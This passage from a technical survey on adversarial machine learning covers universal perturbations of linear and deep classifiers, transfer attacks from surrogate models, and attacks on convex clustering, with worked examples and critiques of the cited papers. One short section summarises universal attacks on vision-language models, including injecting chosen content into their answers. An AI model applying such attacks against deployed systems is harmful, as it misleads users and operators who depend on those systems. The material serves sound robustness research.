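The sum penalizes points that score below 1 for their correct class. Points that score exactly 1 lie at distance 1/‖w‖ from the decision boundary, so keeping ‖w‖ small keeps the boundary away from the data. The constant C sets the balance between a small penalty and a small ‖w‖. The training problem is convex, but the results below depend only on the final w and b, so they hold for any linear classifier.

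### Why one class always escapes

Adding r to every input changes every score by the same amount, w·r. If w·r is negative, all scores fall, so inputs with negative scores keep their labels. If w·r is positive, inputs with positive scores keep theirs. A universal perturbation can therefore change labels in only one of the two predicted classes, so its fooling rate cannot exceed the share of inputs in the larger class.

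If five inputs have scores 4, 2, 1, −1 and −3, lowering every score by 5 changes three labels, a fooling rate of 60%. Raising every score by 4 changes the other two, so no shift changes more than three. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) had already noted in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* that the limit on the fooling rate is one half when the two classes are equal in size.

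To reach the limit, the attacker moves every input perpendicular to the boundary, from the larger class towards the smaller, far enough for the most distant member of the larger class to cross. With a smaller budget, attacking the smaller class can fool more inputs. Suppose 60 inputs lie 2 units from the boundary on one side and 40 lie 1 unit from it on the other. A budget of 1.5 can fool all of the 40 but none of the 60. Su and colleagues also give a formula for the fooling rate at a given budget, but it covers only attacks on the larger class, so it can underestimate the rate that a small perturbation can achieve.

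A class-universal perturbation is a single vector meant for the inputs of one class. An attacker might prefer it because a classifier that fails on one class arouses less suspicion. It can make a binary linear classifier mislabel every member of that class. For such a classifier, the best universal perturbation with a large budget is the class-universal perturbation for the larger class.

### More than two classes

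A multiclass SVM has a weight vector wₖ for each class k and picks the class with the largest score wₖ·x. Adding a perturbation r to the input changes the score of class k by wₖ·r. Let m be the class with the largest wₖ·r. An input labelled m keeps that label, because m's lead over every other class cannot shrink. Whichever class m is, the fooling rate is therefore at most one minus the share of inputs in the smallest predicted class.

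A large enough budget also reaches this bound. These scores have no constant term, so multiplying an input by a positive number leaves its label unchanged. If we add a large enough multiple of an input from class m to every input, the score of m rises most and every input is classified as m. For example, adding a bright enough picture of a 5 to every digit makes the classifier label them all as 5s.

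Su and colleagues instead step along the weight vector of the rarest class. They assume that this favours the rarest class, which is usually reasonable but not guaranteed. For example, suppose three classes have weights (1, 1), (3, 0) and (−4, −1), and the first is the rarest. A step along (1, 1) changes their scores by 2, 3 and −5, so it pushes inputs towards the second class rather than the first.

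### Experiments on digits and photographs

Su and colleagues trained linear SVMs on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. All sizes in the table are L2 norms. The single-input column gives the average length of the shortest perturbation computed separately for each image.

| Task | Average image | Average single-input perturbation | Universal perturbation | Universal fooling rate |
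|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 and 1 | 8.79 | 1.74 | 3 | 53.66% |
| Dogs and trucks | 30.45 | 0.13 | 0.5 | 52.93% |
| All ten digits | 9.30 | 0.20 | 1 | 90.48% |
| All ten CIFAR-10 classes | 29.97 | 0.07 | 0.5 | 89.60% |

The test set for the first task contains 2,115 digits, of which 1,135 (53.66%) are ones. This share equals the fooling rate, so the attack reached the bound by changing the ones' labels to zero and leaving the zeros' labels unchanged. It needed a norm of 3, well above the single-input average of 1.74, because the same vector has to push even the ones farthest from the boundary across it. For dogs and trucks, the fooling rate of 52.93% is 425 of the 803 test images. The classifier labelled more of these images as dogs than as trucks, and the perturbation changed the dog labels to truck.

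With ten classes, the smallest share is at most 10%, so the bound is at least 90%. Both results are close to the bound. The SVMs classified the perturbed digits as 5s, the rarest predicted label, and the perturbed photographs as automobiles. Class-universal perturbations of similar size made them classify 6s as 8s and horses as deer.

Su and colleagues observe that a very small perturbation fools the classifier more easily on the photographs, which have more features than the digits. But the two datasets differ in many other ways. For example, a 0 is easier to tell from a 1 than a dog is from a truck. Tanay and Griffin's test with enlarged digits also suggests that the number of features alone is not the cause.

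### Universal perturbations of deep networks

Deep networks have universal perturbations too. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) builds them by going through a set of training images one at a time. Whenever the current vector fails to fool an image, the method uses DeepFool to find the shortest extra step that would, adds that step to the vector, and shrinks the result if it exceeds the size limit.

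They used 10,000 images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and limited the perturbation's max norm to 10 grey levels. On 50,000 images not used in the computation, the fooling rate ranged from 77.8% for the network VGG-19 to 93.7% for VGG-F. Even a vector computed from 500 images, fewer than one per class, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new images. On CaffeNet, a universal perturbation with an L2 norm of 2,000, about 4% of an average image's norm, had a fooling rate of 85%, compared with 10% for a random vector of the same norm.

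The multiclass bound is almost uninformative here. With 1,000 classes, the smallest share is at most 0.1%, so the upper bound on the fooling rate is at least 99.9%. Every fooling rate in the experiment is below that, but nearly any other result would be too.

The proof also describes where the perturbed images end up, which can be checked. For GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew an arrow from each class to the label that most of its perturbed images received. The arrows formed separate clusters, and within each cluster most arrows pointed to a single label. The algorithm does not require such dominant labels. The proposed explanation is that they occupy large regions of the input space.

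*NAG* (2017), which trains a network to generate universal perturbations, reports that under the 2016 attack, 173 categories made up 95% of the predicted labels. So the perturbed images concentrate in some classes, but they don't all go to one. This is weak evidence against a linear account, because a multiclass linear classifier also assigns perturbed inputs to several classes until the perturbation is large enough for one class to win on every input.

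### Tests with two, four and seven classes

The bound is restrictive when there are few classes. Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, attacked seven deep network designs on three medical tasks. One task was to distinguish chest X-rays showing pneumonia from normal ones, with 270 test images of each kind. The bound implies that a single perturbation could fool a linear classifier with balanced predictions on at most 50% of these images.

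Fooling rates for VGG16 and VGG19 reached only 49% to 50%, and both networks put most perturbed images in one class, as the SVM result predicts. The other five networks exceeded the limit, with fooling rates between 67.6% and 81.7%. Inception V3, which had the highest rate, was 97.6% accurate on clean images, so its larger predicted class contained at most 52.4% of them. The same vector must therefore have changed many predictions from normal to pneumonia and many from pneumonia to normal.

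With a curved boundary, a single perturbation can change the outputs for inputs from both classes. Suppose a classifier outputs "yes" when x² − 1 is positive and "no" otherwise. It outputs "no" at x = 0 and "yes" at x = −1.5. Adding 1.5 to both inputs moves them to 1.5 and 0, and both outputs change.

On retinal scans with four equal classes, the linear bound is 75%, and none of the seven networks exceeded 74.9%. Inception V3 put most of the perturbed scans into one class. The skin-lesion images came in seven very unequal classes, and the perturbation sent most of them to two of the rarer classes, which made up 98 and 39 of the 3,015 test images. This also fits the linear theory, in which an attacker fools the most inputs by pushing everything into the rarest class. VGG16 was an exception and put most images into a class with 335 members.

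Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022), in *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, found both kinds of behaviour in one network, Inception V3. It misclassified almost every test image under a perturbation computed from X-rays. When they computed the perturbation from ordinary photographs instead, the network classified most images as "normal" and the fooling rate levelled off at about 50%. The network thus has a direction that acts as it would on a linear classifier, but an attacker with access to X-rays can find one that fools more images.

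### The role of curvature

The first explanation for why one vector works on so many images was that the boundaries near different images face in similar directions. For a binary linear classifier, they all face the same way. For CaffeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues collected the shortest perturbation for each of many images and found that these lay mostly in a small subspace. A random vector from the 100 leading directions fooled 38% of new images, compared with 10% for an unrestricted random vector and 85% for the universal perturbation.

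Their 2017 analysis explains part of the shortfall. If boundaries are locally flat and the directions perpendicular to them span m dimensions, there is a vector v of length proportional to √m such that either adding or subtracting it changes the label of most inputs. For a linear classifier with L classes, m is at most L − 1. For deep networks, m is typically larger than the number of classes, so the guaranteed perturbation is too long to explain the small ones attackers find.

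When the boundaries near many images curve inwards along the same directions, one short vector can cross most of them. If an image lies one unit from a flat boundary, moving parallel to the boundary never reaches it. But if the boundary curves around the image like a circle of radius 5, the centre lies 4 units behind the image, and moving 3 units sideways in either direction reaches the circle, since 3² + 4² = 5². Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proved a version of this, in which the universal perturbation gets shorter as the boundaries curve more sharply in the shared directions.

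They tested it on LeNet, using 100 CIFAR-10 images to find the shared curved directions. Random vectors from that subspace fooled the network on nearly 85% of new images. The original algorithm did about as well but needed at least 2,000 images. Vectors from the subspace of perpendicular directions did worse. This is good evidence that the linear explanation misses the main cause, at least for a small network.

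### What the shared directions do for the network

In a binary SVM, the universal perturbation points along w, the only direction the classifier uses, so an SVM made insensitive to it could no longer distinguish the classes. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, found something similar in deep networks. Moving images along one strongly curved direction sent most of them towards a particular class, such as "frog", largely regardless of their content. Unlike in a linear model, adding and subtracting the direction often had the same effect. When they kept only the components of each image along a fairly small number of such directions, the networks retained much of their accuracy. They concluded that suppressing these directions must reduce accuracy.

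Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) compared the class scores of an image, a perturbation and their sum in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*. For a targeted universal perturbation, which aims at one chosen label, the scores of the sum closely followed those of the perturbation and were almost uncorrelated with those of the image. In their words, "images behave like noise" to the perturbation. The effect was weaker for untargeted universal perturbations and absent for perturbations made for a single image. A multiclass SVM shows the same pattern for a simpler reason. Its scores add exactly, so a large enough perturbation outweighs any image.

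Retraining on universal perturbations has had mixed results. Five extra passes reduced the fooling rate of a newly computed perturbation on VGG-F from 93.7% to 76.2%, but a further round raised it to 80.0%. A possible reason, on the curvature account, is that a network that resists some of the shared directions can still be fooled along others. When Hirano and colleagues ran five rounds on Inception V3, the fooling rate fell from 70.2% to 13.1% on retinal scans but only from 92.2% to 82.1% on skin lesions. On X-rays it fell from 81.7% to 46.7%, and the network now labelled most images normal. Retraining had therefore removed the two-way attack but left the one-way attack, which also works on a linear classifier.

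Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025) reported a more successful defence in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*. They found that universal perturbations concentrate activity in the deeper layers on a few features, so they retrained networks on images altered to produce the same concentration, using at most 5% of the training data. Across seven networks, the average success rate of targeted universal perturbations fell from 79.4% to 2.8%, while accuracy on clean images fell by about two percentage points. The loss of accuracy that Jetley and colleagues predicted may therefore be small when the network can learn to rely on other features, though a targeted attack must produce a specific label, which is harder than just changing the label.

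### Models that combine images and text

Recent attacks target vision-language models, which take both images and text. One cannot add a small vector to a word, so *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) pairs one perturbation for all images with a fixed replacement word for the text, to make models match images with the wrong captions. *LAMP* (2026) attacks models that answer questions about several images at once. It succeeded about 70% of the time against each of two defences, while an earlier method succeeded 56% of the time against one of them. According to *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), no earlier work had tested universal attacks on driving systems built on vision-language models.

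The SVM result suggests a baseline for multiple-choice questions. If a model's answers are spread evenly over three options, a perturbation that makes it always choose the same option changes two-thirds of them. The bound sets no useful limit for free text, which has no short list of classes. A changed answer also may not be the one the attacker wanted. A large enough perturbation makes a linear classifier give every input the same label, but *VisInject* (2026) treats disrupting a vision-language model's answer and injecting chosen content into it as separate outcomes, and scores 6,615 pairs of responses on both.

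## Attacks computed on a simple model and tried on a deep one

Attackers often cannot inspect the model they want to fool. They can instead train their own model for the same task, called a surrogate, then compute a perturbation on it and apply that perturbation to the target. Transferability is the tendency of an attack computed on one model to work on another. If attacks computed on linear classifiers regularly fooled deep networks, attackers could use a linear classifier as the surrogate for a deep network.

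### The angle between two gradients

Let g be the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the input, and ĝ the surrogate's. Under an L2 budget of ε, the best perturbation for the straight-line approximation of the surrogate is r = εĝ/‖ĝ‖. To first order, it raises the target's loss by

r·g = ε‖g‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker with full knowledge of the target would raise the loss by ε‖g‖, so cos θ is the fraction of that damage a surrogate can achieve. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived this result and call cos θ the gradient alignment.

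Suppose the target's gradient is (3, 4), the perturbation is limited to length 0.1, and the target makes an error once its loss rises by 0.4. An attack along the target's own gradient raises the loss by 0.5. A surrogate with gradient (4, 3), which has a cosine of 0.96 with the target's, gives the perturbation (0.08, 0.06). This raises the target's loss by 0.48, enough to cause an error. A surrogate with gradient (15, −8), at 81° to the target's, gives (0.088, −0.047), which raises the loss by only 0.076. That attack would need a perturbation of length 0.52 to succeed.

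Under a max-norm budget, only the signs of the surrogate's gradient matter. A surrogate gradient of (4, 3) has the same signs as the target's gradient, (3, 4), so its FGSM perturbation is also the best one against the target. A surrogate gradient of (15, −8) gives the perturbation (0.1, −0.1), which lowers the target's loss by 0.1.

When inputs have many coordinates, an attack computed on a surrogate model can be useful even if it aligns only weakly with the deep network's gradient. In 3,072 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.018 with that gradient. A surrogate attack with a cosine of 0.2 therefore does about eleven times as much damage as random noise of the same length, though only a fifth as much as a direct attack.

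There can be many such directions. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, proved that up to 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of at least α with the gradient, which gives 25 directions for α = 0.2. On handwritten digits, with perturbations limited to an L2 norm of 5, they found an average of 44 perpendicular directions that fooled a small fully connected network, about 25 of which also fooled a deeper one. For a pair of convolutional networks, an average of 15 directions fooled the first network, and 2 of these also fooled the second.

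### Linear surrogates against deep targets

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, computed attacks on each of five kinds of model trained on handwritten digits and tried each attack on all five. The models were logistic regression, a linear SVM, a decision tree (a series of threshold tests on single pixels), a nearest-neighbour classifier (which copies the label of the most similar training image) and a convolutional network. They also attacked an ensemble in which the five models voted. The table gives the share of adversarial images that each target misclassified.

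| Target | Attacks computed on logistic regression | Range over all surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 91.43% | – |
| Decision tree | 87.42% | 47.20% to 89.29% |
| Ensemble of all five | 44.14% | up to 44.14% |
| Deep network | below 38.27% | 0.82% to 38.27% |

Logistic regression was a better surrogate than the deep network for every target except the deep network itself. Some of the lowest rates may be due to weaker attacks, since the perturbations computed on the decision tree were about a tenth the size of the others in the L1 norm.

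In their better-known attacks on commercial services, Papernot and colleagues asked each service to label 800 images, trained a logistic regression surrogate on the answers, and made Amazon's classifier mislabel 96.19% of images and Google's 88.94%. Amazon's classifier was also logistic regression. Google had not disclosed its method, but Papernot and colleagues suspected that it was a shallow model too, so these results do not show that simple surrogates fool deep networks.

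*A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos, 2018) reports a larger test on digits, using 50 convolutional networks and 50 linear SVMs, each trained on 10,000 randomly chosen images. Attacks computed on the SVMs fooled the networks only slightly more often than random noise did, at max-norm budgets up to 0.4, but attacks computed on the networks fooled the SVMs much more often than noise did.

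One likely reason is that a binary linear classifier's gradient has the same direction for every input of a class. Its attack therefore applies the same perturbation to every image of that class and doesn't account for how a deep network's gradient changes from image to image.

Tramèr and colleagues' measurements of decision boundaries give more support to simple surrogates. They compared logistic regression, an SVM and a deep network on digits and on Android malware. In most cases, two models' boundaries were closer to each other in a given direction than either was to the input. For example, logistic regression's boundary was about 4 units from a digit in the direction of the nearest digit of another class, and the other models' boundaries were within 1 unit of logistic regression's. An attack that goes somewhat past the surrogate's boundary should therefore also cross the target's. The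 SVM was again a poor surrogate, because the boundaries were much farther apart in the directions of attacks computed on it.

### What can be proved

For linear classifiers, Charles and colleagues proved that a shared direction always exists. Let w* be the weight vector of the SVM with the widest possible margin on a training set that a linear classifier can separate perfectly. A standard result gives w* = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, where no αᵢ is negative and Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0. Now take any other linear classifier, w·x + b, that labels every training point correctly. Because Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0, we can add b to each term without changing the sum:

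w·w* = Σ αᵢyᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) > 0

The angle between w and w* is therefore below 90°, so a large enough step along w*, away from the correct class, fools every such classifier. They also proved a version for two classifiers trained on separate samples from the same source. If both are confidently right on most of their data and their weights are not too large, there is very probably a single direction that fools both on most training points.

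Their result for neural networks covers two-layer networks of max(0, ·) units whose output weights are never negative. The inputs that such a network labels −1 form a convex set, meaning that the set contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Let p be a training point labelled −1 and q one labelled +1, and suppose the network classifies both correctly. If some input in the set could move forever in the direction q − p without leaving the set, then so could p, because the set is closed and convex. But p would then reach q, which is outside. So adding the vector q − p, scaled up if necessary, to any input that the network labels −1 changes the label to +1. The same vector works against every network of this kind that classifies p and q correctly, and against linear classifiers that do so, because their classes are convex too.

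An attack that fools a simple model need not fool a network, even if both label the original points correctly. Suppose (0, 0) has label −1 and the points (−1, 1) and (1, 1) have label +1. A linear SVM trained on these points has the boundary x₂ = 0.5, so the attack computed on it moves (0, 0) straight up. A network that computes max(0, x₁ − 0.5) + max(0, −x₁ − 0.5) and outputs +1 when the total is positive also labels all three points correctly. But its output doesn't depend on x₂, so moving (0, 0) straight up never changes its label. Moving (0, 0) towards (1, 1) fools both models once it passes (0.5, 0.5).

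These theorems establish nothing about small perturbations. Adding q − p to p gives q, which really belongs to the other class and so would not be considered an adversarial example. Charles and colleagues leave a limit on perturbation size to later work.

### Which surrogates work best

Demontis and colleagues related transferability to three measurable quantities: the size of the target's gradient, which limits the damage any attack can do; the alignment between the surrogate's and the target's gradients; and the variance of the surrogate's loss at a given input when the surrogate is retrained on fresh samples.

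If a surrogate's gradient varies a lot with the training sample, it can align less well with the target's gradient. Suppose the surrogate's gradient equals the target's plus perpendicular noise from the training sample. The cosine between the two gradients is 0.71 if the noise is as long as the target's gradient, and 0.32 if it is three times as long. Regularisation reduces this noise, so a strongly regularised surrogate should produce attacks that transfer better.

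They tested this by training models to tell 8s from 9s, with separate sets of 5,900 images for surrogates and targets. They compared strongly and weakly regularised versions of linear SVMs, SVMs with a kernel, logistic regression, ridge classifiers (linear models fitted by regularised least squares) and small neural networks. For every model type, test-time attacks computed on the strongly regularised surrogate transferred better on average, even when the surrogates had only a fifth of the training data. The results on Android malware were similar. Alignment also predicted how close a surrogate's attack would come to the success of an attack computed on the target itself.

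Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary is another possible explanation. Take the input (1, 0) and two classifiers whose boundaries pass through the origin, one with weights (1, 0) and the other tilted by 80°. The shortest attack on the untilted classifier has length 1 and also reaches the tilted boundary. The shortest attack on the tilted classifier has length 0.17, but an attacker would have to extend it to 5.8 to reach the untilted boundary. This matches Demontis and colleagues' observation that strongly regularised surrogates require larger perturbations.

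Their comparison does not show that a linear surrogate is better than a deep one. They caution that their measure of complexity applies only to models trained with the same algorithm. Half of the target models were linear, which favours linear surrogates in the average.

The advice differs for poisoning, where the attacker must also account for how the altered data changes the trained model. Demontis and colleagues added up to 125 poisoned points to 500 training digits. The best surrogates were mostly regularised about as strongly as the target. Variability mattered less, and more of it helped when the surrogate was an SVM. Neural networks resisted poison computed on strongly regularised linear surrogates, perhaps because they could fit the poisoned points without changing their other predictions. On a smaller dataset of faces, strongly and weakly regularised surrogates did not differ clearly.

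### Current vision models

Recent attacks on vision models usually use deep surrogates, as *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) describes. A common test is to compute attacks on ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, and apply them to the newer ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) also uses this test. The usual max-norm budget for transferred attacks is 16/255, while direct attacks commonly use 8/255 or less.

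Evidence from deep surrogates partly supports the advice to choose a smooth surrogate. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) computed attacks on four small networks, each with and without adversarial training, and tried them on larger ones. With a budget of 16 grey levels, attacks from the adversarially trained surrogates reduced the accuracy of ordinary targets to 26.6%, compared with 32.9% for attacks from ordinary surrogates. For adversarially trained targets, the figures were 13.2% and 48.1%. Adversarial training makes the loss less curved, so smoothness may explain part of the advantage. The much larger advantage against adversarially trained targets suggests that similarity between surrogate and target also matters.

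*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) took two versions of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and varied how strongly they favoured simple functions. Attacks computed on the models with the strongest preference worked best on other models, though an intermediate setting did not fit this trend in one of the two experiments.

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their robustness to direct attack, picked ten surrogates, one at random from each tenth of the ranking, and found that a surrogate's robustness was not a significant factor in transferability. This differs from Awad and colleagues' result but is compatible with it, because they compared defended surrogates with undefended ones. A sample of ten surrogates could also be too small to reveal a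 moderate effect.

These comparisons support using a smaller or smoother deep network as the surrogate, but none of them includes a linear surrogate. The best direct evidence on those is still the digit experiments, where attacks computed on linear models did poorly against deep targets.

### From a deep network to hand-made features

In *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) tested whether attacks computed on a deep network fool older image classifiers. These classifiers use a histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), a hand-designed summary of the edge directions in each small cell of an image. This summary is coarse, so it might discard the fine detail of an adversarial perturbation.

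They computed FGSM and ten-step PGD attacks on VGG16, a deep convolutional network, using CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 64 × 64 pixels. They then extracted HOG features from the altered images and gave them to classifiers trained on features from clean images. The table gives accuracies for their baseline version of HOG. The cross-validated column shows accuracy on clean images held out of training.

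| Classifier | Clean, cross-validated | Clean, main test | FGSM, 4/255 | PGD, 4/255 | FGSM, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 26.9% | 54.3% | 30.4% | 37.0% | 13.9% |
| Decision tree | 23.4% | 35.2% | 20.8% | 23.4% | 14.9% |
| Linear SVM | 41.3% | 42.0% | 27.4% | 32.5% | 17.7% |
| Kernel SVM | 33.4% | 74.3% | 31.0% | 43.2% | 13.2% |

At the smaller budget, accuracy fell by between 16.6% and 59.1% of its clean value across all versions of HOG. In the best version, FGSM reduced the kernel SVM's accuracy from 86.2% to 59.8%. The same attack reduced the accuracy of AlexNet, a deep network, from 90% to about 77%. Hsain and colleagues concluded that hand-made features give no inherent protection.

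The results at the smaller budget are weaker evidence than they appear. Hsain and colleagues attacked the training images and fitted the final classifiers to clean versions of the same images, so the main test seems to partly measure memorisation. The kernel SVM's accuracy fell from 74.3% to 31.0%, which is only slightly below its 33.4% on clean images outside its training set. An alteration could cause this drop just by stopping the SVM from recognising its training images. The linear SVM had memorised little, so its fall from 42.0% to 27.4% is more convincing. At the larger budget of 8/255, all four classifiers fell well below their cross-validated accuracy.

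Even those larger drops may not be specific to adversarial perturbations, because the comparison includes clean, FGSM and PGD images but none with random noise of the same size. Random noise can also disturb edge directions, especially in smooth parts of an image.

FGSM reduced accuracy more than PGD did for every classifier and every version of HOG. Hsain and colleagues suggest that PGD relies on features specific to VGG16 that HOG discards. But AlexNet, which does not use HOG, also lost more accuracy to FGSM. The size of the perturbation may also matter, since FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the full budget and PGD does not have to.

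### A shared direction can have different causes

When an attack transfers, both models are sensitive to the same perturbation, but they may be sensitive to it for different reasons. Suppose two models answer "yes" when their score is positive. At a distance x from the input along some direction, one model's score is 0.5 − 5x and the other's is 0.5 − 50x². A perturbation slightly longer than 0.1 in that direction fools both, the first because of its slope and the second because of its curvature. Penalising the slope at the input would protect only the linear model, because the curved model's slope there is already zero.

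Reversing the perturbation raises the linear model's score but fools the curved model just as well as the original does. Jetley and colleagues found strongly curved directions in deep networks, and moving either way along them often fools the network. So even if an attack computed on a linear surrogate fooled such a network, that would not confirm the linear explanation of the network's weakness.

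Models can also share a weakness because of the data. Tramèr and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions on the data, shifting inputs along the difference between the class averages fools both linear models and quadratic ones, which also use products of pairs of input features. Two models may also share a weakness because they arrange their internal features in similar ways.

Two models can both be vulnerable without sharing a weakness. Tramèr and colleagues modified the digit images so that attacks no longer transferred between a linear model and a quadratic one, although both models were accurate and attacks computed on each model still fooled that model.

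## Clustering: exact thresholds and a test on deep clustering

A clustering algorithm trains on the same points it sorts into groups, so an attacker who moves one point can change how other points are grouped. For convex clustering, which Zheng and Li chose for their case study, one can calculate exactly how far a point can move before the groups change. Deep clustering, in which a neural network does the sorting, also fails under attack, but the published attacks on it work differently.

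### One centre for each point

Convex clustering gives every data point xᵢ its own centre yᵢ and chooses the centres that minimise

½ Σ ‖yᵢ − xᵢ‖² + γ Σ wᵢⱼ ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖

where the second sum runs over all pairs of points. The first term keeps each centre near its own point. The second pulls the centres together, with a strength set by the penalty γ and the weights wᵢⱼ. The norm has a kink at zero, so a finite pull can hold two centres at exactly the same place. Points whose centres coincide form a cluster.

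Sun, Toh and Yuan (2018), in *Convex Clustering*, proved a condition under which the method recovers a given partition. Let n be the number of points, n_α the number in cluster α, and D_α the largest distance between two points in that cluster. When all weights equal one, the method recovers the partition if

D_α / n_α ≤ γ for every cluster α, and

γ < (distance between the averages of α and β) / (2n − n_α − n_β) for every two clusters α and β.

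The first inequality makes γ large enough to hold each cluster together, and the second keeps it small enough that no two clusters merge. With unequal weights, every two points in a cluster must also have a positive weight between them, and n_α times that weight must exceed the total difference in how strongly the two points are tied to the other clusters. Zheng and Li apply these conditions to the perturbed data. If those data satisfy them for the original partition, the attack has not changed the clusters.

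Calmness is a general way to describe the robustness of learning models. A model is calm if, for small perturbations ε, any new solution near the old one lies within L‖ε‖ of the old solution set, for some constant L. Convex clustering with fixed weights is calm with L = 1, because its solution is a proximal mapping of the data, and such mappings never increase distances. The centres therefore cannot move farther than the data did. The clusters can still change, because they depend on whether two centres coincide, and an arbitrarily small movement can separate two centres.

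### Four points on a line

Zheng and Li's example has four points, 0, 2, 10 and 14, each with weight one. The intended clusters are {0, 2} and {10, 14}. The largest distances within them are 2 and 4, so γ must be at least 4/2 = 2. Their averages, 1 and 12, are 11 apart, so γ must be below 11/4 = 2.75.

Now move the third point from 10 to t. The condition becomes

|14 − t| / 2 ≤ γ < (t + 12) / 8

together with γ ≥ 1. Some value of γ satisfies it whenever t lies between 8.8 and 22.67, and Zheng and Li conclude that the partition is safe over that whole interval. But the γ that works changes with t. At t = 22 it must lie between 4 and 4.25, and no such γ would have recovered the original clusters.

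Suppose instead that γ stays at 2.5. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each centre is zero. For points on a line, this means that each centre equals its data point, plus γ for every centre above it, minus γ for every centre below it. Centres that coincide can pull on each other with any strength up to γ. In the original data, 0 and 2 share the centre 1 + 5 = 6, and 10 and 14 share the centre 12 − 5 = 7. (Zheng and Li give the solution as 1 and 12, but those are the cluster averages.)

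If the third and fourth points had separate centres, the third centre would be at t − 2.5, with two centres below it and one above. The fourth would be at 14 − 7.5 = 6.5, with three below it. The third centre is below the fourth only if t is below 9. At t = 8.9 the four centres are 6, 6, 6.4 and 6.5, so the second cluster has split. If t is above 14, the same calculation gives a split once t exceeds 19. The safe interval at γ = 2.5 is therefore 9 to 19.

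The move to 8.9 also shows that calmness is not enough to keep the number of clusters the same. The data moved by 1.1 and the centres by only 0.78, but two clusters became three.

The margin depends heavily on γ, even among values that all recover the original clusters:

| γ | Safe positions of the third point | What happens below them |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 10 to 18 | the second cluster splits |
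| 2.5 | 9 to 19 | the second cluster splits |
| 2.6 | above 8.8, up to 19.2 | the third point joins the lower cluster |
| 2.7 | above 9.6, up to 19.4 | the two clusters merge |

At γ = 2, even the smallest downward move of the third point splits its cluster. At γ = 2.6, the point can move down by almost 1.2 without splitting it.

Zheng and Li's wider interval has some practical justification. Sun and colleagues note that analysts usually cannot check the recovery condition before they know the clusters, so they solve the problem for a series of γ values and compare the results. An analyst who repeated this after the attack could still find the original partition, but would have no way of knowing it was the right one.

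### The attacker's two problems

Zheng and Li write the attack as a bilevel problem in two ways. Let U(ε) measure how far the clusters under perturbation ε differ from the original ones. The first problem fixes a budget a and looks for the most damage:

maximise U(ε) subject to ‖ε‖ ≤ a

The second fixes a level of damage δ₀ and looks for the smallest perturbation that achieves it:

minimise ‖ε‖ subject to U(ε) ≥ δ₀

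In both, the clusters must come from solving the convex clustering problem on the perturbed data.

For U they study a measure δ from Biggio, Pillai and colleagues (2013), in *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?* It goes through every pair of points and counts those that are together in one clustering and apart in the other, and it counts each such pair twice. If there are two clusters before and after the attack and s of the n points change sides, a pair is affected when exactly one of its members has moved. That gives

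δ = 2s(n − s)

The attack problem for the four points with γ = 2.5 is small enough to solve by hand. If the attacker moves the third point down by 1 or less, δ is 0. A shift between 1 and 1.5 splits the second cluster, which affects one pair, so δ is 2. At 1.5 the third point joins the lower cluster and δ rises to 6. The worst damage with a budget of 1.2 is therefore 2, and the smallest downward shift that causes a damage of 6 is 1.5.

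Zheng and Li argue that δ is flawed because it doesn't always increase when more points move. For five points in clusters {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5}, moving points 3 and 4 to the second cluster gives δ = 2 × 2 × 3 = 12, and moving 2, 3 and 4 gives the same score, 2 × 3 × 2 = 12. They conclude that δ properly measures damage only while fewer than about half the points move.

The tie is correct, however, because cluster names carry no information. The second attack produces the groups {1} and {2, 3, 4, 5}. If we call the larger group the first cluster, as before, only points 1 and 5 have changed cluster. Moving s points always gives the same partition as moving the other n − s and swapping the names. Much the same applies to their example with clusters of nine, one and one. Moving six points out of the large cluster, three to each small one, scores 66, and moving eight, four to each, scores 64. With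 the best choice of names, six points have changed cluster in both cases.

Zheng and Li recommend the Rand index, the share of pairs on which two clusterings agree, as an alternative. One minus the index is δ divided by n(n − 1), so it is the same measure on a different scale.

Two of the properties they require of U conflict with their other results. U must be positive for every nonzero perturbation, but it is zero inside a safe interval. U must also never decrease as the perturbation grows, but in their experiment the number of changed labels peaks and then drops.

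### Iris, Seeds and Wine

The experiments use one feature from each of three standard datasets. For Iris, a set of flower measurements, Zheng and Li took 100 flowers and added the same shift to the fourth feature of five of them. No label changed for shifts between −1.15 and 4.30. At 4.30, six labels changed and δ jumped to 2 × 6 × 94 = 1,128. Zheng and Li had shifted only five flowers, so at least one of the other 95 changed cluster.

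They then looked for the most damaging shift within a budget, first by trying every value on a fine grid and then with fmincon, a general-purpose optimiser. The table converts δ to the share of pairs affected.

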